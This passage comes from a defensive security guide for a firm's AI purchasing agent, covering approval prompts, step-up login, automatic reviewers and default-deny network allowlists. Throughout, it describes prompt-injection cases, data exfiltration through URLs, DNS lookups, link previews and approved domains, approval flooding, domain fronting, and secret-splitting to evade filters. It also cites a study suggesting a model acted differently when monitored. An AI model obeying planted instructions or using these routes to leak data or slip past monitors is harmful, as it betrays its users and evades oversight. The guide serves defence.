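The main argument for letting a model draft the policy is that people can't write policies fast enough. *Sapien* makes this argument for general-purpose agents, whose appropriate actions vary with every request. It concludes that current models can write detailed policies from trusted requests on their own, without people checking them. Its evaluation also uses a demanding test of whether a policy would permit any successful attack if the attacker fully controlled the agent.

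Models may also be more thorough than people at turning policies into rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), one model translated instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into formal rules while another criticized the drafts. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules. But if the firm's written policy doesn't cover changed bank details, a faithful translation won't either.

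However, precise enforcement can make a bad rule look reliable. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception produces a wrong decision even when a program applies it consistently. The purchasing agent's policy may contain such a mistake, because it limits `amount` to 2,000 without mentioning currency. If the payment tool accepts currencies other than euros, the agent could send 2,000 British pounds, which is more than 2,000 euros. A model could easily make the same omission, and an owner who has not read the tool's documentation would probably miss it.

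Deriving rules from an agent's past behaviour avoids relying on a vague request but introduces other errors. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns policies this way and acknowledges that rare but legitimate inputs may fall outside what it has learned. For example, an invoice from a supplier that bills once a year would look unusual, just as a fraudulent invoice would. More general rules admit rare legitimate inputs but weaken the protection.

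Model-written policies therefore make the most sense for general assistants, where the realistic alternative is often a very broad policy or none. Even there, a person should write the outer limits, and the model should only narrow them for each task. The purchasing agent needs about ten rules that rarely change, so the owner can approve each one. A model can still help by drafting a second policy from the same description of the job, and the owner should investigate any differences between the two.

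Whoever writes the rules should test them before the agent uses them and again whenever a tool changes. *ToolGuardian* recommends scenarios written by someone other than the policy's author, and mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors to see whether the existing tests catch them. For example, the firm could change the limit in the `allow` rule from 2,000 to 20,000 euros. If every test still passes, none of them checks whether a payment of 5,000 euros is referred to the owner.

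## Asking a person to authenticate before a risky action

Under its policy, the purchasing agent must ask the owner before it pays a new account, spends more than 2,000 euros or sends a document to a supplier. The firm can rely on the answer only if it knows that the owner gave it and saw what would happen, and a pop-up with a "yes" button isn't enough to confirm either.

### A fresh login, message by message

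*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) is a general standard that lets an online service demand a more recent or stronger login. Suppose the owner logged in with a password at eight in the morning, and a 2,600-euro invoice comes due at two in the afternoon.

1. The payment program sends the request with a valid token, which carries the scope `payments:create`.
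2. The payment service rejects it with HTTP status 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. The response includes one or both of two requirements. `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, and `max_age` gives the maximum number of seconds since the person last actively logged in, for example 300.
3. The program opens the authorization server's login page in the owner's browser and passes on these values.
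4. The owner logs in as required. The authorization server issues a new token that records the kind of login (`acr`) and its time (`auth_time`).
5. The program repeats the payment request with the new token.
6. The service checks the two records and accepts the payment.

Refreshing a token does not change its `auth_time`, so an agent can't use a refresh to make the morning's login look recent. If the owner can't log in as required, the authorization server should return an error, because the service would reject a weaker token again and the agent would get stuck in a loop. A malicious service could also abuse step-up authentication to trigger login prompts at any time, which is another reason to connect the agent only to services the firm has reviewed.

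This procedure shows that someone with the owner's credentials was present at a certain time. Scope step-up in the Model Context Protocol changes what the token permits and uses a different response, status 403. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, explains why confusing the two is dangerous. Monday's login is poor evidence that anyone is at the desk on Thursday, even though a permission granted on Monday is still valid. An agent that responds to a stale login by requesting wider scopes therefore gets more permissions when there may be nobody watching it.

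Some calls need both a new login and additional scopes, and a service may list the missing scopes in the same response that requires the login. As of September 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not adopted RFC 9470, so a firm that uses MCP tools has to build the new login into its own approval page.

Even a complete RFC 9470 exchange proves only the owner's identity, not their approval of a particular payment, because it ties the login to a token. If the service accepts logins up to five minutes old, an agent compromised by prompt injection that can use the new token has up to five minutes to make a different payment with it.

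### What makes an approval count

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs.

A confirmation question in the agent's own chat window doesn't verify who is answering, because anyone who can write there can reply. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it both times. A browser consent page can fail in the same way if the agent controls the browser. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in a web page can make browser agents authorize access not mentioned in their task.

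The request should therefore go from the enforcement point to the owner over a channel the agent can neither read nor write to. This could be a separate phone, although in tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. The phone offers protection when the agent or an attacker controls that computer.

The content of the approval screen made a much larger difference. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden recipient. The researchers showed the request to 15 current language models acting as automatic approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when a trusted program wrote the description from the actual tool call. Across all the attacks in this test, the trusted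 description raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these results show how much information the agent's description can hide, but not how often an owner would notice the difference.

Even an accurate approval screen doesn't protect the owner if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could check eight for this problem. In four of those eight, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. The enforcement point should store the exact call, show the owner that stored copy, and run only that copy, once and within a short time. If even one digit of the account number or amount changes, the owner has to approve again.

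### Passkeys, phone requests and a second person

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The owner's phone holds the private key, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. At login, the phone signs a fresh challenge from the website. The signature works only for that website, so a lookalike login page cannot use it, and there is no code that an agent could copy into another request.

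Kodathala and colleagues also use the passkey to sign the action. Their program computes a digest of the tool call (a short value that changes if any detail of the call changes) and puts it in the challenge that the passkey signs, so the signature covers only that payment. But the phone doesn't display the challenge, so the owner still relies on the approval page to show the payment accurately.

A login page works if the owner is at the computer, but an agent often runs while its owner is elsewhere. In that case, the payment program can use a backchannel request. It contacts the authorization server directly, the server sends an approval request to the owner's phone, and the program collects a token after the owner approves. The usual standard is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which can carry the payee and the amount when combined with Rich Authorization Requests.

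Anyone who can trigger approval requests can send many of them. Kodathala and colleagues' system limits the number of requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Even so, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. That range depends on how the simulation models a tired person, but the firm should still set a low limit. For example, if the purchasing agent sends more than three approval requests in an hour, the program can suspend it and tell the owner why.

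For the largest payments, the firm can require two people to approve. If each catches 60% of fraudulent requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 16%. Suppose a 10,000-euro payment to a new payee has a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. The second approver then reduces the expected loss by 0.005 × 10,000 × 0.24, or 12 euros, for about a euro's worth of time. In practice, two colleagues who see the same convincing invoice tend to make the same mistake. If the second catches only a tenth of the frauds that the first misses, the saving falls to 2 euros. The second approver therefore needs a separate login and should decide without knowing the first person's decision. Calling the supplier would make the second check more independent than rereading the same screen.

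### One request, written badly and well

The forged email from the supposed paper supplier leads the agent to request a payment of 1,850 euros to a new account. A poor prompt, written by the agent, might look like this:

```
The paper supplier's invoice matches the open order.
Go ahead with the payment?
[Yes]  [No]
```

The statement is true, and the prompt omits the only fact that matters. A program outside the model could build a better one from the stored call, the order sheet and the supplier record:

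```
PAYMENT TO AN ACCOUNT THE FIRM HAS NEVER PAID

Amount           1,850.00 euros
New account      ends in 4471
Stored account   ends in 0926, last paid 12 November
Source           email received today; reply address not on file
Order            318, open, 1,850.00 euros
Your rule        Ask before paying an account that is not on file

If you approve, the money will go to the new account instead of the one you normally pay. You can check this by phoning the supplier on the number in your records.

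[Reject]  [Open email]  [Approve with passkey]
```

The owner can see the mismatch without remembering the supplier's account number. The phone number must come from the firm's records, because the forged email may contain the fraudster's number. If the firm includes the agent's explanation, it should put that text in a separate box marked as unverified.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks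 fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
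| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. With only 20 volunteers per design, the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

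Even with the best design, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had reason to be alert because half the requests they saw were unsafe. An owner who sees one fraud in several hundred requests will probably do worse. "Sorting actions into risk tiers" assumes a 0.6 chance of catching an illegitimate request, which is therefore plausible for a good prompt that appears rarely but too optimistic for a bare "yes or no".

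### Consent fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares this with a login attack in which a criminal with a stolen password keeps sending login notifications until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can also lead people to approve requests without reading them, even with no attacker involved, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to resume the work.

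The most widely repeated figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

These figures alone don't show that users make mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from careful users of an agent whose requests are mostly safe. A high rate also doesn't show that users want the agent to act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work.

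To measure how often people approve dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm any project of their own, which probably made them less careful. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier.

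A drop this large would remove most of the purchasing firm's benefit from asking. Under the rule in "Sorting actions into risk tiers", an owner who caught only 13.6% of frauds would save 1.02 euros per request about a 1,500-euro payment to a new payee, barely more than the 1 euro that asking costs.

Code reviewers show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. Part of the rise may have come from reviewers learning which agents to trust, but the drop in comments suggests they also looked less closely.

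People also miss attacks when there is no permission prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. Of those given a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 25.0% of those who had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output. The alert helped because it appeared at the right moment. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants.

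### Asking less often

Tiers are the simplest remedy, but they work only if someone makes firm decisions, which people are reluctant to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

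The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group asked about every action. When a prompt appeared for an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although the study didn't test this. Some of the excessive actions were also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 rule-setters who were asked about it approved. A firm should still use "never" wherever it can, because a person in a hurry can approve any prompt.

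An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it often grants far too much access. In a 16-person study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 participants said they used such buttons simply to dismiss prompts. The system tested in the study limits each lasting permission to a set scope, such as one folder. The purchasing agent's approval page should never offer "always allow payments", but it could offer "always allow payments up to 2,000 euros to this account" after the owner has verified the account by phone.

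Batching collects approval requests into one daily list, which spares the owner repeated interruptions. It suits invoices because few of them are urgent. A button that approves everything is dangerous because one forged invoice among nine real ones looks routine. The approval page should let the owner approve payments to stored accounts together but require a separate decision for each new account.

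Approving a whole plan gives the owner more context than approving each step separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage with plans, although many rejections may reflect dislike of the approach rather than a danger they spotted. Plan approval is weaker for invoices, because the fraudulent account number appears only after the owner has approved the plan. The owner can still approve a plan if a program then prevents the agent from departing from it and requires a new decision before the agent uses a new account.

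A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can affect, so many of them need no approval prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A firm can likewise let its agent compare prices and draft replies inside a sandbox. A bank transfer only works if it leaves the sandbox, so the requests that remain are the ones that most need careful review.

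### Automatic reviewers

A classifier can approve or deny some of those requests in the owner's place. It is usually a second language model that checks each proposed action against the user's instructions and a list of dangerous behaviours. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and 21 research proposals. They found that users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

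Published error rates vary enormously:

| Test | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary internal actions |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | As above |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
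| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | As above |
| Outside test of three products, original requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Same test, with the permitted scope written down | 8–26% | 2–3% |

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files. An action counted as bad if it affected anything outside a predefined set. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files without specifying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

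In 132 of the 143 bad actions, the agent broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, so the reviewers were guessing. More capable models didn't consistently guess better. Both kinds of error fell greatly when each request included one sentence about which files, owners and environments the agent could touch. When the agents repeated the tasks with those sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A person who knew whose files they were might have caught the mistake without being told the rule, which is a good reason to send unclear cases to someone who knows the business.

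The companies' own figures come mostly from cases where the danger was easier to recognize. Anthropic's 17% is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, an instruction to "clean up" some code does not authorize overwriting its history.

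For routine coding, these reviewers are probably better than a tired person. In the tester study, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Payments are different because the firm has only about 23 requests a month and a single mistake can cost thousands of euros. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. The firm can use a classifier to block suspicious calls before they reach the owner, but it should not be able to approve a payment that the policy reserves for the owner.

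### When nobody answers

The owner will sometimes be unavailable when a request arrives, for example on a plane. The program must never treat a missing reply as approval, so the payment stays unpaid while the agent carries on with the other invoices. At a fixed deadline, such as the end of the next working day, the request expires, and the program sends a new one only after checking the order and the account again. Otherwise the owner might return on Monday and approve a request for an order that someone cancelled on Friday.

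A refusal and a timeout need different handling. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex responds to a refusal by telling the agent not to seek the same result by another route. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action unsafe. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. Claude Code has a similar limit, and if it reaches that limit while running without a user interface, it stops because there is nobody to ask.

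*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to try alternatives after a refusal, so telling the agent not to look for another route is not enough. If the owner rejects the payment to the new account, the enforcement point should block every further payment for that order until the owner reopens it. A prompt-injected agent then can't split the 1,850 euros into two smaller requests.

The firm should also name a deputy who has a separate passkey and can approve payments up to a set amount. Without a deputy, an urgent invoice during the owner's holiday creates pressure to share the owner's phone or switch off the check. If neither person responds, the firm may have to pay a late fee, which usually costs much less than a fraudulent transfer.

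## Blocking outbound actions unless they are allowed

The purchasing agent's policy stops it from emailing the supplier list to a stranger. But if the agent can open web pages, it could still send the list out by including it in a web address it requests, which a rule about `send_email` wouldn't block. Under default deny, the firm blocks every route out of the agent's environment except those each task needs.

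### Routes out of the agent's environment

Six kinds of outbound action can carry data away.

| Action | Where the data travels |
|---|---|
| Web request | In the address, the headers or the body |
| Name lookup | In the host name that a program looks up |
| Email or chat message | In the text, the attachments or the choice of recipients |
| Code push | In files, commit messages or branch names |
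| Form submission | In any field |
| Link or image in the agent's answer | In the address that the reader's program loads |

Reading a web page counts as a web request because a program has to send the page's address before it can receive the page. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's website and put the paper supplier's agreed price at the end of the address. When the agent requests the page, the price is recorded in the website's log, even if the page is blank. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen in the background, for example when a program loads an image, so the user may see nothing.

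A name lookup can leak data even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Before a program connects to a host, it looks up the host's numerical address in the domain name system. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers these lookups, and so receive any data written into the first part of the host name.

Links in the agent's answers can leak data through somebody else's program. Chat services such as Slack fetch the links in a message to build previews. Willison (2024) describes how a chatbot hijacked by prompt injection could post a link with private data in its address, and fetching the preview would send that data to the attacker. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that nobody has to click the link. A firewall around the agent doesn't block the request, because it comes from the chat service. Apps that post to Slack can turn previews off for each message, and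 the purchasing firm should display the agent's reports as plain text without images.

### How much a list of destinations helps

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, asked an agent to summarize web pages that contained instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. The agent used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Data leaked in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the agent's answer showed no sign of the leak. The researchers then tested several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

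| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instructions never to obey web content | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Instructions and tags | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 0% |

The model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs with the allowlist, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. The blocking was expected from the design, because the attacker's server was clearly not on the list. A current frontier model would probably obey far fewer of the attacker's instructions.

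NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks such systems to find their weaknesses, also puts network controls first. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls for coding agents:

1. Block network access except to known destinations.
2. Block writing files outside the agent's working folder.
3. Block changes to configuration files anywhere.

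The second and third controls protect the first, because an agent that can edit its own settings could add the attacker's server to the allowlist. For the network, the team recommends narrow allowlists, name lookups only through trusted servers, and a company-wide denylist that individual users can't override. The team based its ranking on experience, and the guidance gives no measurements.

### Building the allowlist

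The purchasing firm can set up default deny in six steps.

1. Record what the agent contacts during a week or two of copied tasks. The copies should contain invented suppliers and prices, so that an attack in this period finds nothing worth stealing.
2. Write a separate allowlist for each task. A combined list would let the invoice session, which can read supplier records, reach every price site.
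3. Remove the agent's direct route to the internet and send its traffic through an egress proxy, a program that checks each outbound request. Like any enforcement point, the proxy must run outside the agent's control.
4. Block everything else, including lookups of host names that are not on the list.
5. Log each refusal with the destination, the program that made the request and the reason.
6. Have a person review every proposed addition.

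The recording will miss rare destinations, such as the website of a supplier that bills once a year. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains can take some trial and error. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes how to refine the list in OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. The operator watches the log of refusals, edits the policy and loads the new version while the sandbox keeps running. A firm that handles sensitive data from the first day can skip the recording and start with an almost empty list.

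Step 3 requires support from the operating system. A coding tool can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA's red team explains that it can't monitor the other programs that command starts. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands can reach the network only through the proxy. This restriction also breaks some legitimate programs. Anthropic notes that most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed host.

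A record of blocked requests is only useful if somebody reads it. When the firewall blocks a request from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, according to GitHub (2025), so the code reviewer sees it. The purchasing firm can add blocked requests to the owner's weekly log review. The proxy should record them, since an agent compromised by prompt injection might leave out the entry that reveals the attack.

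Some systems let a person decide during the task whether to allow a request. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes one example, NemoClaw, in which an operator approves or denies each request to an unlisted destination in real time. This suits a developer who knows what the program is supposed to download. A business owner has less information to judge by, and Lan and colleagues doubt that users can usually tell a genuine "connectivity check" from a malicious one. The firm should refuse unlisted destinations during the session and consider adding them to the list afterwards.

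NVIDIA's red team advises against remembering any approvals, because an attacker can exploit a permission granted earlier for a good reason. An allowlist is a set of remembered approvals, so adding an entry needs more thought than approving a single action.

### Rules for host, method, path and program

A rule that names only a host allows everything the site offers. The rule below, in a simplified notation, limits the price-comparison session to one use of one site.

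```
allow  host     prices.example
       method   GET
       path     /products/*
       query    id in PRODUCT_NUMBERS
       program  /firm/price-checker
```

The `host` line stops the agent from contacting other servers. An exact name is safer than a wildcard because a pattern such as `*.example` matches every site whose name ends in `.example`.

The `method` is the kind of web request. `GET` requests a page and `POST` submits data, so this line prevents ordinary uploads. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting that permits only `GET` and two other methods meant for reading. Restricting the method does not stop the agent from putting a secret in the address of a `GET` request.

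The `path` and `query` lines limit that address. The path excludes the site's contact form and customer reviews, and the query accepts only product numbers from the firm's own list. An injected agent can still leak a little information through its choice of product. With 200 products, each request can convey log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A 20-digit account number contains about 66 bits, so the agent could encode one in nine requests. Only somebody who can read the price site's logs would receive it, which makes this a minor risk for most firms.

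The `program` line lets one program reach a destination that others can't. In OpenShell, a package installer may contact the package registry, while a script written by the agent may not. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* explains that the proxy queries the operating system to identify the program that opened the connection and also checks the programs that started it. The proxy stores a digest of each program at first use and denies the connection if the file later changes. These checks don't help if the agent controls what an allowed program sends. For instance, an agent that may push code with `git` can put a secret in a file and push the file.

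Web connections are normally encrypted, so the proxy can check methods and paths only if it decrypts the traffic. OpenShell decrypts a connection when the rule for that connection identifies web traffic, and otherwise lets the contents through unread. By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy reads only the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a malicious program could bypass this check with domain fronting, naming an allowed host but addressing the encrypted request to another site on the same hosting network.

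### Defaults in current products

The makers' documentation describes very different starting points.

| Product | Default access | Unlisted destinations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Commands have no network access | The user must approve the command | Web search, which uses a stored index |
| Codex cloud | None once the agent starts | Blocked | Setup scripts, which have full access |
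| Claude Code on the user's computer | No network sandbox; if switched on, its allowlist is empty | The user is usually asked | The web-fetching tool, local tool servers and hooks |
| Claude Code cloud | Package registries and other listed sites | Blocked | GitHub, connectors and hosts with a stored key |
| OpenShell | Destinations in the default policy | Blocked | Requests to a managed model service |
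| Gemini in Chrome | Sites judged relevant to the task | A separate model checks relevance | The first version had no separate list of read-only sites |

Changing one setting can remove a safe default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a user turns on network access for Codex's commands without also turning on its network proxy, the commands get unrestricted access. The proxy's allowlist starts empty, so a user who turns on both has to add each allowed destination.

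Claude Code's outbound restrictions have exceptions that are easy to miss. On the user's computer, the sandbox covers only shell commands, so allowing a single domain there doesn't limit the agent's web-fetching tool. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has turned on a separate setting that makes the program exit instead. In the cloud version, connectors reach outside services through Anthropic's servers, bypassing the allowlist. Anthropic advises users to turn off any connector they don't need.

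Default deny can be inconvenient, as OpenShell shows by blocking unlisted connections from the start. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the standard policy works for Claude Code, needs additions for OpenCode, and doesn't cover Codex at all. Until the operator writes a policy for Codex, the proxy blocks even Codex's requests to its own model.

A browser agent needs a different arrangement because its job is to visit websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for each task, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. A checking model that doesn't see unfiltered web content decides whether a new site is relevant. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking site, and the agent is meant to pause before sending a message or completing a purchase.

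Other makers put convenience first, such as Cursor, which gives its cloud coding agent internet access by default and makes network restrictions optional. Firms comparing products should therefore check the actual settings, because an agent that "runs in a sandbox" may or may not have open internet access.

### Leaks through allowed destinations

An attacker can use an allowed server to collect stolen data if that server accepts text from anyone. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews the domains that companies most often allow. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, a registry of JavaScript code, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could publish private data there. GitHub accepts public repositories from anyone, and Google's document service also hosts forms that anyone can create. A wildcard entry that covers a cloud provider's domains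 is riskier, because any customer, including the attacker, can rent a server whose name matches it.

These domains are hard to avoid. OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies for Codex cloud includes both github.com and google.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing github.com can let data leak.

Anthropic's own product Claude Cowork had this flaw. The agent had to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on the same service. The destination check allowed the upload because the address was approved. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the access token issued for that session. An upload to another customer's account would need a different token, so the proxy would reject it.

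ChatGPT had a related flaw that let an attacker get the model to build a link containing private data. Approving reputable sites is a weak defence because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's server. The security blog Embrace The Red reports in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI added a check of the link's exact address around August 2025. The blog considers the problem harder to exploit now but not solved.

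Both fixes narrow what an approved destination can do. A firm has four ways to achieve this.

**Narrower paths** suit sites that the agent only reads. The firm allows the page the agent needs but not the site's upload and comment functions. This works poorly for services where reading and writing use the same address. The proxy should also check every redirect as a new request.

**Fixed accounts** prevent an agent from using an attacker's account on an allowed service. The proxy attaches the firm's own credential and rejects requests that carry any other. Claude Code's cloud version does part of this for GitHub, where a proxy holds the user's real credential and refuses API requests for repositories that are not attached to the session. That proxy does not limit which branches of an attached repository a push can change. Fixed accounts also don't help if the firm's own account can publish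 publicly, since anyone can read a public repository, whoever owns it.

**Content checks** inspect what the agent is about to send. OpenAI says its Safe Url tries to detect when a web address would pass information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Simple filters that search for passwords or account numbers are easier to build but also easier to evade. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split a secret over several requests, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognizable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. Splitting the secret also made the attack fail more often.

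Lan and colleagues' own results are weak evidence that such filters work. No data got out in 30 runs with a filter for suspicious keywords, or in 30 runs with a filter for random-looking text. But with the second filter the model never tried to send anything, although a filter should affect only what happens after an attempt. They suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when monitored, but don't show how it would have known it was being monitored.

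**Keeping private data out** of sessions that read untrusted content is the most dependable of the four, because it removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta and so works even if every other check fails. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never entered. Claude Code's cloud version accordingly adds stored keys to a request only after it has left the agent's virtual machine. But many tasks need the private data; the purchasing agent, for example, can't check an invoice without seeing the order.

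The firm should use the last method wherever it can and fixed accounts or narrow paths everywhere else. Content checks are worth adding for data with a predictable form, such as account numbers, but they will not catch a paraphrased price.

### The purchasing agent's outbound list

The agent's two kinds of session get separate lists.

| Session | Destination | What the proxy allows |
|---|---|---|
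| Both | Model provider | Requests with the firm's own key, which the proxy adds |
| Invoices | The firm's mail, order and payment programs | Only requests within the session's permissions, such as one email to the supplier's stored address |
| Prices | 12 approved price sites | Read product pages, using product numbers from the firm's list |
| Both | Everything else | Nothing |

The small mail, order and payment programs run on the firm's own server. They hold the credentials for the outside services, so the agent can't log in to the mail provider with an attacker's account. The payment program also applies the list of approved payees ("Limiting fraud and money laundering through agents that pay"). The invoice session has no web access, so it can't open links or load remote images in emails.

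These rules will block some legitimate work. Suppose the agent attempts about 660 outbound actions in its first month, not counting payments, and the list blocks 33 legitimate ones, or 5% of all attempts. The owner would then do that work by hand.

| Blocked work | Times | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a supplier's new contact person | 8 | 3 | 24 minutes |
| Download an invoice from a link in an email | 9 | 2 | 18 minutes |
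| Look up a price on an unlisted site | 12 | 2 | 24 minutes |
| Fill in an order form on a supplier's website | 4 | 6 | 24 minutes |
| **All** | **33** | | **90 minutes** |

At 40 euros an hour, this costs 60 euros a month. The owner can reduce the cost without adding strangers to the list. Five of the eight new contacts will write again, so the owner phones those suppliers and adds the new addresses to the suppliers' records. The nine linked invoices come from three billing portals, so the firm has a separate program download them and pass the files to the agent. In later months, these changes leave 19 blocked actions, which take 57 minutes to handle and cost 38 euros.

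Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much a leak would cost. If a stolen supplier list would cause 10,000 euros of losses, they pay for themselves if they have at least a 0.38% chance (about 1 in 260) of preventing such a leak each month. That chance seems plausible for an agent that reads strangers' email every day, but the owner cannot measure it.

Judging the restrictions one at a time is more practical, because most of them cause no inconvenience. For example, blocking the rest of the web in the invoice session disrupts nothing once the portal downloads work. Filling in the order forms by hand takes 24 minutes a month, but the owner should keep doing it because each form accepts free text and an order commits the firm to spending money. The restrictions on the price sites are the best ones to relax, since the session that visits those sites holds no supplier records.

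### Research on the open web

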